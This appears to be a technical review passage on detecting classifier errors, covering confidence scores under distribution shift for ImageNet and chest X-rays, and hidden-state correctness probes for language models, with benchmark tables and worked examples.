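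The choice of network matters as much as the choice of method. The clean AUROC of MSP ranged from 0.848 to 0.878 across the five networks in the CANARY table, a slightly wider range than the band containing most methods on ResNet-50. These AUROCs aren't strictly comparable, but the range is hard to reconcile with a fixed ceiling for the task. The large study by Galil and colleagues also found that temperature scaling alone changed the ranking for many ImageNet classifiers. Saturation therefore describes the methods tested on this ResNet-50 better than it describes error detection in general.

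A shortage of errors could plausibly explain weak heads on small datasets, but not on ImageNet. Even if the network were right on 95% of the 1.28 million training images, the heads would have 64,000 errors to learn from. Their weakness there probably comes from using the same features as the classifier's final layer, which in theory limits what they can add, and from being trained on errors on training images instead of new ones. The benchmark included no head trained on held-out errors, the design that showed an advantage on CIFAR-100 in Rabanser and Papernot's experiment. The two heads' low rankings are therefore evidence only against the simplest way of training them.

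The tuning objective explains more of the pattern. Temperature scaling is tuned on validation data to improve the probabilities, and it improves calibration. The Mahalanobis method is also tuned on validation data, but to recognise corrupted images, and it can't rank errors among clean ones. Gogulapati fitted the three-part score to produce good probabilities, and it did, but it ranked errors worse. CANARY, whose weight is chosen by AUROC, is the only one of these four methods to improve AUROC. The benchmark's procedure has a similar but smaller effect. Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to fourteen ways of turning each distributional method's output into a score and reported the best. Most methods are within 0.014 of the baseline, so this choice alone could move a method several places in the ranking.

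MSP needs none of this tuning and still does well, probably because cross-entropy training rewards a classifier for giving each input accurate class probabilities. If those probabilities were exactly right given the features, MSP would equal the chance that the prediction is correct, and no other score computed from the same features could rank errors better on average. Real classifiers' probabilities contain errors, and the table for CANARY suggests that a feature score can add more when those errors are larger. To check whether a feature score helps, a developer can choose its weight by AUROC on held-out images, allowing zero, and then compare the combined score with MSP on other images, using the same classifier.

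## How the methods behave under distribution shift

In the benchmark of Mucsányi and colleagues, the Mahalanobis method was the worst at ranking errors on clean ImageNet photographs but the best at telling corrupted photographs from clean ones. The benchmark ran both tasks on artificially corrupted images, whereas other studies have tested confidence scores under natural shift, using new classes and X-rays from new hospitals.

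### Detecting corrupted photographs

ImageNet-C applies damage such as noise and blur to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. Mucsányi and colleagues used severity two for their main detection test, which lowers the classifier's accuracy by 27%. DDU's feature density had the lowest AUROC of the eighteen methods, at 0.675.

The Mahalanobis method had an advantage at severity two because its final step was trained on photographs corrupted at the same severity. At severity three, the deep ensemble and the shallow ensemble (one network with several output layers) overtook it, and at severities four and five it fell below the ordinary classifier. Its AUROC kept rising with severity, but the others' rose faster. Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that a detector trained at one severity may not generalise to higher ones. The Mahalanobis method's lead also shrank with severity on CIFAR-10,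 although the reason there may simply be that it was the first method to get close to the maximum AUROC.

DDU's last place doesn't rule out using feature density to detect corruption. Unlike the Mahalanobis method, DDU never saw a corrupted image, and the two methods also use different layers and estimate covariance differently. Running the Mahalanobis method without its corrupted training examples would help separate the effects of these differences, but the benchmark doesn't include that test.

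### Why new classes are a different problem

Density methods looked much better in their original tests. DDU separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.979. But house numbers differ from CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles in content, colour, background and layout, so a detector can succeed by using any of these differences.

The more robust a classifier is to corruption, the harder it is to detect that corruption from its last-layer features. A good classifier should give a slightly blurred photo of a dog nearly the same features as a sharp one, which leaves little information about the blur. Earlier layers probably keep more information about blur and noise, which may have helped the Mahalanobis method. Unfamiliar animals don't create the same conflict, because giving them the same features as known animals doesn't make the classifier more accurate. Feature collapse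 may still cause their features to overlap.

Corruption can also make an image ambiguous. Blur removes the details that distinguish two similar breeds, so softmax entropy should rise even if the features remain common. One benchmark result fits this explanation. With a Gaussian process as the final layer, the average entropy of the sampled predictions, meant to measure aleatoric uncertainty, detected corruption better than the disagreement between samples, meant to measure epistemic uncertainty. DDU can't use this signal because it uses only the density for detection and reserves its softmax output for measuring ambiguity.

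Belghazi and Lopez-Paz argued that foreign datasets and artificial corruptions are too simple to show how a classifier would handle unfamiliar objects in practice. They clustered the ImageNet classes by their average features and took the known and unknown classes from opposite sides of the resulting tree. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 without spectral normalisation, using softmax entropy as the score.

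| Classifier | AUROC for new classes | Familiar images accepted | New-class images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.869 | 94% | 38% |
| Single network, temperature scaling | 0.864 | 94% | 36% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.874 | 94% | 38% |

Softmax entropy was the best of the scores compared, and neither temperature scaling nor an ensemble changed its AUROC much. A density like DDU's did not give competitive results in this comparison, though each covariance matrix was estimated from very few images.

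The last two columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar validation images. At this threshold, the single network accepted 62% of the images from new classes, even though its AUROC was 0.869. An engineer who can tolerate few false alarms needs this figure as well as the AUROC. Larger networks rejected many more of the new-class images than smaller ones.

### Ranking errors on corrupted photographs

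On ImageNet, corruption reduced accuracy much more than it affected how well the methods ranked errors. As Mucsányi and colleagues raised the severity from one to five, accuracy fell below 25%, but the AUROC for errors stayed almost constant for every method except Mahalanobis, which ranked errors badly at every severity. The lead of the two evidential methods grew as the corruption got worse.

The Mahalanobis method improved when the test set contained both clean and corrupted photographs. The classifier makes more mistakes on corrupted photographs, so any score that detects corruption also tends to find mistakes in such a mixture. This can be useful, but it doesn't help someone whose images are all corrupted.

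Accepted predictions can become less reliable under distribution shift even if AUROC stays constant. Suppose a threshold accepts 78% of right predictions and 22% of wrong ones, which is typical of an AUROC of about 0.86. On clean images with an accuracy of 0.785, 93% of the accepted predictions are right. If accuracy falls to 0.25 and the threshold still accepts the same shares of right and wrong predictions, only 54% of the accepted ones are right, because many more of the predictions are wrong to begin with.

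In the benchmark, the area under the accuracy–coverage curve also exceeded plain accuracy by a larger margin as severity increased. Mucsányi and colleagues conclude that the scores become relatively better at selective classification. However, the gain over plain accuracy would grow even if the quality of the ranking stayed the same, because the largest possible gain rises from 0.19 at an accuracy of 0.785 to 0.35 at an accuracy of 0.25.

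An AUROC computed over many types of corruption can also be high when the confidence score doesn't separate correct from incorrect predictions within any one type. Suppose the classifier has an accuracy of 0.9 on one type and 0.1 on another, and the confidence score is 0.9 for every image of the first type and 0.1 for every image of the second. Within each type the AUROC is 0.5, because all the scores are equal, but for the two types together it is 0.90. A hospital with one faulty scanner needs the ranking within a single type of corruption, which an AUROC for all of ImageNet-C doesn't measure.

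### Is the size of the dataset the reason?

On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues found that the AUROC for detecting errors fell along with accuracy and calibration got worse, although the loss of accuracy was very similar to that on ImageNet. They attribute the difference between the datasets to scale, suggesting that corrupted images are less of a problem on ImageNet because its training set covers such a wide range of natural images.

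This is plausible, but the two experiments differ in much more than the number of images.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | 1.28 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Network | Wide-ResNet-28-10 | ResNet-50 |
| Starting weights | Random for most methods | Pretrained on ImageNet |
| Training in the benchmark | 200 epochs for most methods | 50 epochs |
| Batch size | 128 | 2,048 |

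Any of these could affect how confidence responds to corruption. The best methods also started higher on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.95 on clean images, which leaves more room for a decline. Many mistakes on clean ImageNet photographs seem to involve ambiguous images, and corruption may mostly add more of the same kind. On CIFAR-10, the few mistakes on clean images may be quite unlike the many on corrupted ones.

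Mucsányi and colleagues trained networks on 10%, 50% and 100% of CIFAR-10 for another purpose. They tested them on clean images and reported average uncertainties, so their results don't measure robustness. Testing the effect of scale directly would require training the same network in the same way on increasing shares of ImageNet and measuring the AUROC for errors on the same corruptions. Without such a test, scale remains a reasonable guess.

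The methods also ranked differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each of thirteen metrics, Mucsányi and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the results on the two datasets. The correlation was at most 0.5 for nine metrics, and the best method differed between the datasets for nine as well. The table gives some of the values.

| Metric | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| ECE | 0.610 |
| Selective accuracy | 0.531 |
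| AUROC for errors | 0.515 |
| Detection of corrupted images | 0.368 |
| Accuracy | 0.220 |
| Agreement with human annotators' uncertainty | 0.084 |

The correlations for calibration and for ranking errors are among the four above 0.5, so for these purposes CIFAR-10 is a poor but not useless guide to ImageNet. Correlations also tend to be low when methods perform about equally well, because small chance differences can change their order. Most methods were within 0.014 of the baseline's AUROC for errors on ImageNet and within 0.02 on CIFAR-10. The correlations are a good reason not to choose a method for a large system from CIFAR-10 results, but they are weaker evidence that the methods work differently at a larger scale.

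### Calibration as the shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019), the standard reference on calibration under shift, fitted temperatures on unshifted data and then tested the classifiers on increasingly corrupted images. Temperature scaling worked well on unshifted test data, but calibration worsened as the corruption increased, and deep ensembles did considerably better.

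Mucsányi and colleagues found that ECE on ImageNet was robust to corruption. They showed this only for severity one, the mildest level, so it hardly contradicts the earlier result. Evidential deep learning and the shallow ensemble were better calibrated on the corrupted images than on the clean ones.

Better calibration on corrupted images does not necessarily mean that the classifier has detected the corruption. If a classifier has an accuracy of 0.78 and a mean confidence of 0.70 on clean images, it is underconfident by 0.08. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 0.70 and its confidence to 0.66, the gap shrinks to 0.04, even though confidence fell by only half as much as accuracy. The same drops would make an overconfident classifier's calibration worse. The effect of mild corruption on calibration therefore depends partly on whether the classifier was underconfident or overconfident on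 clean images.

Another metric in the same benchmark gives better evidence. It is the average log probability that a method assigns to the actual outcome, which is whether the classifier's prediction was right or wrong. On ImageNet, it stayed roughly constant for all methods from clean images to severity five. If a classifier had a confidence of 0.785 on every image, clean or corrupted, this average would fall from −0.52 at an accuracy of 0.785 to −1.21 at an accuracy of 0.25. The roughly constant value therefore suggests that the confidence of these classifiers fell substantially as their accuracy fell.

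Ovadia and colleagues also found that classifiers trained on ImageNet became less well calibrated as the corruption increased. A large training set therefore does not guarantee good calibration under shift. The two studies may have reached different conclusions because they trained their networks differently.

Postels and colleagues found that deterministic methods in the narrow sense detected foreign inputs well but ranked errors poorly as the shift increased. The CIFAR-10 results of Mucsányi and colleagues agree with this, but their ImageNet results agree only in part. On ImageNet, SNGP ranked errors about as well on corrupted images as on clean ones. DDU did too, but it used its softmax output for the ranking. The Mahalanobis method ranked errors by feature distance and did badly at every severity, so the criticism by Postels and colleagues still applies to feature distances used as error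 scores.

### Errors and foreign inputs in the same test

A deployed classifier may receive familiar images, some of which it will misclassify, and others from classes it doesn't know. It should accept only the familiar images that it classifies correctly. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) propose using two scores, each with its own threshold. The system accepts a prediction only if one score indicates that the input is familiar and the other, usually MSP, indicates that the prediction is right.

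The metric is a version of the area under the risk–coverage curve that counts every accepted foreign image as an error. The table gives its values for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, and lower values are better. "Near" images come from new classes that resemble the known ones, and "far" images are easier to tell apart from the known classes.

| Score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With MSP, near | With MSP, far |
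|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.241 | 0.098 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.252 | 0.099 | 0.226 | 0.077 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.261 | 0.103 | 0.229 | 0.079 |
| GradNorm (based on gradients) | 0.532 | 0.454 | 0.241 | 0.098 |

The Mahalanobis distance alone did slightly worse than MSP, but combining the two reduced the area by 6% for near classes and 21% for far ones. This supports DDU's idea of keeping feature density and softmax confidence separate instead of adding them. On CIFAR-100, the same combination reduced the area by only about 3% for far classes and under 1% for near ones.

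The combined results are optimistic, however, because at each level of coverage the metric uses the pair of thresholds that gives the lowest risk on the test data. Adding a second score can therefore never make the result worse, since the thresholds can be set to ignore it. GradNorm, the worst score when used alone, gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. Adding it to MSP reduced the area by less than 0.001. Adding the Mahalanobis distance reduced it by 0.015 and 0.021, so most of that benefit is probably real.

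Li and colleagues also ran a fairer test. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and chose the thresholds before testing, with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, then used handwritten digits as the foreign data in the test. The second score was ReAct, which limits unusually large activations before computing a score from the logits. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar images that the system accepts and classifies correctly.

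| Thresholds | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen with CIFAR-10 as foreign data | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Best possible on the test data | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores still improved on ReAct alone by 1.1 points. But the combined system lost 5.9 points on one kind of foreign image when its thresholds were chosen for another kind, so in this example finding the right thresholds mattered more than adding a second score.

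The same paper also proposes SURE+, a training recipe that combines two kinds of image blending with an optimiser that favours flat minima and averaging of the weights over the course of training. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the area for MSP from 0.202 to 0.173 for near classes and from 0.368 to 0.314 for far ones, and raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%. Since this metric counts misclassified familiar images as errors, part of the improvement comes from the better classifier rather than better confidence scores.

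For a larger network fine-tuned on ImageNet, the SURE+ recipe reduced the area for MSP from 0.168 to 0.156 for near classes and from 0.048 to 0.038 for far ones. With ordinary fine-tuning, adding the Mahalanobis distance gave about the same improvement, to 0.155 and 0.040. This comparison somewhat favours the added distance because its thresholds were the best ones for the test data.

### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

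Moving a classifier to another hospital changes the patients, equipment and labelling practices all at once, whereas artificial corruption changes only the image. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States, then tested both on X-rays from that center, from Stanford Hospital and from two hospitals in Hanoi.

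The networks checked each X-ray for up to twelve findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. A network flagged a finding when its output exceeded the threshold for that finding. Chapagai and colleagues used the distance between the output and the threshold, measured in logits, as the confidence score. The table shows how well this score separated the DenseNet's right flags from its wrong ones.

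| Hospital | Flags | Share of flags that were right | AUROC for wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 19,862 | 0.358 | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 480 | 0.529 | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 1,160 | 0.434 | 0.685 |

The NIH AUROC comes from about half of the flags, because the researchers used the other half of the patients to fit combinations of scores.

Confidence separated wrong flags from correct ones about as well at the new hospitals as at the original one, broadly similar to the ImageNet result. But the separation was modest everywhere, with an AUROC between 0.61 and 0.69 across both networks and all sites. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share that were wrong by 6 to 14 percentage points. For the DenseNet in Hanoi, that share fell from 57% to 42%, so a doctor would still have to check every flag.

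The comparison between hospitals is inexact. The NIH labels contain mistakes because software extracted them from written reports. Panels of radiologists agreed on the labels for the other two sites. Some of the "wrong" flags at NIH are probably findings that the labels missed, so the higher AUROC in Hanoi may be partly due to better labels.

The thresholds transferred much less well than the rankings. On X-rays from Stanford, the DenseNet still usually ranked images with fluid in the lungs above those without (AUROC 0.83). But at the threshold chosen on NIH data, it detected only 0.8% of the cases, compared with 42.4% at NIH. The vision transformer detected none. For some other findings, the share of detected cases rose. Chapagai and colleagues recommend choosing new thresholds on a local sample before using such a classifier.

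They also tested whether a second score could improve on confidence. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction, and the score measured how strongly the highlighting was concentrated on the chest. A logistic regression fitted on NIH data combined this score with confidence and a measure of how much the output changed when the X-ray was mirrored. Adding the saliency score changed the DenseNet's AUROC for wrong flags by +0.002 at NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi.

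The loss in Hanoi occurred because the relationship between saliency and errors reversed. At NIH, after accounting for the other two scores, flags with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the regression gave concentration a negative weight. In Hanoi, such flags were more often right. The concentration score did harm only in Hanoi, whereas Gogulapati's added distance in ShiftGuard lowered the AUROC even without a shift.

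Much of the reversal seems to come from the mix of findings. Across all flags, the saliency score had an AUROC of 0.484 at NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi. Within single findings, the median AUROC was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, so the score was nearly useless at both. As in the example with two types of corruption, a score can appear to rank errors just because it differs between groups with different error rates. Refitting the combination on Hanoi labels gave the saliency score a positive weight but raised the AUROC by only 0.009 (95% interval −0.008 to 0.024).

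## Correctness probes on language models

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's hidden state to predict whether the model's answer is right. Unlike an image classifier, a language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For every token, each layer computes a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers that corresponds to an image classifier's features. The probe is often a logistic regression on the hidden state at a chosen layer and token. Training minimises binary cross-entropy on graded answers, as it does for an image classifier's correctness head, and leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

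The choice of token determines what information the probe can use. At the last token of the question, the probe can only estimate how well the model will do on that question. At later tokens, it can also use the model's reasoning and eventually the answer.

### Grading, sampling and wording

Image datasets come with labels, but a person or a program has to grade a language model's written answers, and the probe learns from any grading mistakes. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), the stored labels counted some yes-or-no answers as wrong because the model had written "true" or "false" instead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that a length limit had distorted the labels for school mathematics problems. At 224 tokens, 60.6% of the answers counted as correct. At 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers with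 a readable result were correct, so many of the earlier "errors" were unfinished answers.

*Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks* (Mavi, Jaroria and Sun, 2025) used GPT-5 as the grader, and a manual check found it more than 96% accurate. Even 96% accuracy can be too low when errors are rare. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the grader makes random mistakes 4% of the time. The grader marks 38 right answers as wrong and catches 48 of the 50 real errors, so 44% of the answers it marks wrong are right. Measured against these labels, a perfect probe would have an AUROC of only 0.78.

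A language model can also give different answers to the same question, because it usually samples each token at random. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, the best output for a probe that reads only the question is 0.75. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) therefore trained a probe to predict the share of attempts that succeed. They paused a model partway through a solution, had it write a question about what it was missing, and gave the probe the hidden states from before and after this question. The Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.157 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.121 for one with 14 billion. These scores are hard to judge without the average success rate, because if 90% of answers are right, always predicting 0.9 gives a Brier score of 0.09.

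When a question has several answers, they must all go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the probe can score well on the test by recognising the question. Kirin reports that a similar leak inflated results in an earlier paper on the same model.

The obvious baseline is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its token probabilities. Its weakness compared with a classifier's MSP is that it depends on the answer's wording and length as well as on the model's confidence in the content. If a model asked for the capital of France splits all its probability equally between "Paris" and "It is Paris", each answer has a probability of only 0.5, even though both name the same city. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.98 each have a combined probability of 0.36.

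Mavi and colleagues compared several scores on conversations in which a model answers a series of questions about a text. In detecting errors in single answers, a probe had an AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.849 for a score based on token probabilities and 0.624 for the confidence the model stated in words. A language model fine-tuned to grade the written answers scored higher, at 0.952.

### Predicting correctness before the answer

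Kirin tested whether a probe can predict correctness before the model states an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, is a looped language model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times on every token, so each layer produces four hidden states per token. Kirin took the hidden states from three layers on all four loops, averaged them over the tokens, and joined the averages into a vector of 24,576 numbers. It then compressed this vector with principal component analysis before applying the logistic regression.

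The questions were artificial logic puzzles in which the model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. A truth-table program supplied the right answer. The model answered each puzzle four times, and the probe's input was the puzzle and the first 48 tokens of each answer. Kirin excluded answers that had already stated a conclusion within those tokens, which left 412 test answers, 45 of them wrong.

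| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average and lowest token probability | 0.515 |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.641 |
| Length of the puzzle and of its proof | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned on the same text | 0.770 |

The hidden states contribute less than the gap between 0.515 and 0.758 suggests. The token-probability baseline contains no information about the puzzle, and it can't use the length of the answer because every excerpt has 48 tokens. Adding the lengths of the puzzle and its proof to this baseline reduced the hidden states' gain from 0.243 to 0.073 (95% interval −0.014 to 0.162). Part of that drop may come from a change in how Kirin combined the features.

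The comparison with DeBERTa is less stable than it appears in the table. When Kirin graded each answer by its first stated conclusion instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell to 0.523 and the probe's rose to 0.777.

### Checking a model's verdicts on code

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, studied a case closer to ordinary misclassification detection. A model writes ten programs for each problem, then answers Yes or No to whether each program is correct. This makes the model a two-class classifier, and its confidence is the probability of the token it chose. The researchers ran the programs on tests to see which verdicts were right. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on correct and incorrect programs, was only 57% to 74%, so there were many wrong verdicts to detect.

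The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong verdicts from two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Campos and colleagues trained each probe on programs in one language (Python, C++ or Java) and tested it on new problems, either in the same language or in the other two.

| Score | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
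|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| Probe on the full hidden state | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| Probe on a learned subspace | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

In the same language, the full probe beat confidence by 0.12 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.23 for gpt-oss. But on BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, the gpt-oss probe had an AUROC of 0.507, compared with 0.597 for confidence.

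When the language changed, the full probe lost most of its lead on Qwen3-Coder, but a probe that used only six directions of the hidden state kept more of it. To find these directions, Campos and colleagues copied part of the hidden state from one run of the model into another. Suppose the model answers Yes for program A and No for program B. They trained the six directions so that replacing B's values along them with A's would change the answer for B to Yes. A logistic regression then learns to predict the model's verdict from the six values, and the confidence score is how far its output is from one half. Fitting this probe requires no examples of wrong verdicts, which are usually scarce, although choosing the layer does use them.

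In the new language, the learned directions had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75, while random sets of six directions had 0.48 to 0.61, so the small number of directions doesn't explain the result. But the advantage appeared only on Qwen3-Coder, and it did not hold under a larger change. When Campos and colleagues trained on competition problems and tested on BigCodeBench, every trained method for Qwen3-Coder scored below 0.49, while confidence scored 0.552.

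### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes for question answering and summarisation to measure how performance depends on the training data. They kept the test datasets and the number of training examples (1,800) fixed and changed where the training examples came from.

The metric is the prediction-rejection ratio. It is like selective accuracy but uses the average quality of the accepted answers, rescaled so that a random ranking of the answers scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B, with a small neural network as the probe.

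| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Several other datasets, both tasks | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| Several datasets, other task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 |
| One dataset, other task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

The probability of the whole answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57 on short answers. The middle-layer probe beat this baseline only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. Across eleven trained methods and two language models, only one result on short answers from other datasets beat it, by 0.02. On long answers the baseline scored −0.01, which fits its dependence on length and wording. The probes were also close to chance on long answers outside their training data.

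Stacey and colleagues arranged the five settings from nearest to farthest, but the middle-layer probe did worse after training on one dataset from the same task than after training on one from the other task. This may be chance, since results vary between training runs, or it may mean that task similarity is a poor guide to how well a probe transfers.

The choice of hidden states has little effect on a probe's score on the training datasets but a considerable effect on other datasets. Averaging the hidden states over the answer scored 0.58 on the training datasets, and using only the last token scored 0.57. On other datasets, the average scores were 0.27 and 0.20. The choice of grader also matters. For long answers, a probe trained on a language model's grades scored −0.08 when AlignScore, a model that checks agreement with a reference answer, graded the test answers. A probe trained on AlignScore's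 grades scored 0.39.

One remedy is to rely on the probe only near its training data. Stacey and colleagues combined the probe's output with the answer's probability, weighting the two by the input's Mahalanobis distance from the training data. The probe contributes nothing when an input is farther away than half of the training examples. For short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on several other datasets. In the remaining settings it scored 0.57, the same as the answer's probability alone.

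The researchers think the probes fail because the information remains in the hidden states but its relation to correctness changes between tasks. Linear probes still work when trained and tested on the same dataset. But when the researchers projected the hidden states of trivia answers onto two directions fitted to another task, good and bad answers largely overlapped. Suppose one feature is high for correct trivia answers and a different one is high for good summaries. A probe trained on trivia would put all its weight on the first feature and rank summaries at random, although a probe retrained on summaries would rank them well.

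The same evidence could also be explained by the probe learning something that merely correlates with correctness in each dataset, much as the saliency score for chest X-rays depended on the mix of findings.

### Right answers or easy questions?

Question difficulty is the most obvious confound for a correctness probe. A probe that recognises only which questions are easy can have a high AUROC, even though it can't tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

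*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) describes several such shortcuts. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, the topic predicts its errors. Yes-or-no questions are easier to guess than open ones. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If a key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the answer "mathematics" counts as an error, and a probe can learn which topics have incomplete keys.

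Seo and colleagues propose measuring how well information about the question alone predicts correctness, then subtracting this from the probe's performance. Kirin's second experiment shows that subtraction can't divide up the information that the probe and the baseline share. It used 1,164 harder puzzles and added six facts about each puzzle to the token-probability baseline. The baseline had an AUROC of 0.681, the hidden states 0.683, and both together 0.734. Subtracting the baseline's AUROC from the combined AUROC leaves 0.053 for the hidden states, and subtracting the hidden states' AUROC leaves 0.051 for the baseline, so most of the information is common to both.

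Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question avoids this problem, because both have the same topic and difficulty. Kirin's probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), so it detected more than difficulty. It may have detected answers that reach a conclusion early, since across all 237 pairs it chose correctly 76% of the time when the wrong answer reached its conclusion first, but only 52% of the time otherwise. The classifier based on word frequencies did as well on the 73 pairs, so the clue was also present in the text. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs on school mathematics and 57% on a related model, and both intervals included chance.

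Campos and colleagues made the same comparison for probes that predict whether a program is correct. The table's first row is for a probe that reads only the problem. Its AUROC within a problem must be close to 0.5, because every program for that problem follows the same text.

| Where the probe reads | Qwen3-Coder, all programs | Qwen3-Coder, same problem | gpt-oss, all programs | gpt-oss, same problem |
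|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any code | 0.891 | 0.514 | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| At the end of the code | 0.895 | 0.620 | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the program added almost nothing to the overall AUROC, so the objection applies fully. The gpt-oss probe did contain information about individual programs, but its AUROC within a problem fell to 0.623 in a new programming language.

How well a probe can predict correctness from the question alone may also depend on how long the model reasons afterwards. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on gpt-oss-20b's hidden states before it answered had an AUROC of only 0.64 at high reasoning effort. A small neural network reached 0.76 from the same hidden states, so a linear probe's poor result doesn't prove that the information is missing.

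Recognising difficulty helps in deciding which problems to check, since it shows where a particular model tends to fail, but it doesn't help in choosing among several answers to one problem. Kirin found that when four finished answers were available, the early probe gave no measurable improvement over using their agreement together with simple features such as length and token probability. Detecting a likely error also doesn't fix it. Luo and colleagues used their probe to decide when a model should stop and ask a question, and the interruptions were as likely to spoil a correct solution as to fix a wrong one.

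A probe might also succeed by recognising a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests for this with control probes trained on labels shuffled within each position. On average, their AUROCs were lower than the original probes' by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another. Position therefore can't fully explain the original probes' performance, but question difficulty might, because a probe that recognises easy questions would also beat the control. Text length is another possible shortcut. In one comparison in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, a rule based on length beat two kinds of probe in all 20 runs.

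### Correctness or the model's own opinion

Even a probe that separates two answers to the same question may be detecting the model's own judgement of each answer, which usually matches whether the answer is correct. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) distinguished the two by asking four models whether their own answers were correct. The informative cases are right answers that the model confidently labels wrong and wrong answers that it confidently labels right. A probe that detects correctness should score the first group higher, while one that detects the model's judgement should score the second higher.

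Lu built a probe from the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers, using one of each per question. Lu trained each probe on either mathematics problems or questions about film actors, then tested it on the other subject. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probe favoured the endorsed wrong answers, even though its training labels recorded only correctness. Lu then estimated separate directions for belief and correctness. The belief direction transferred between subjects for every model, while the correctness direction did worse than chance.

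Lu chose these cases because belief and correctness conflict in them, and the study doesn't estimate how often that happens in ordinary use. A probe for belief works well when the two agree, but it gives high scores to the model's most confident mistakes, which users most need to catch. The code study suggests that hidden states can reveal some of these mistakes, because its probes detected wrong verdicts better than the model's own confidence did, at least on familiar programming languages.
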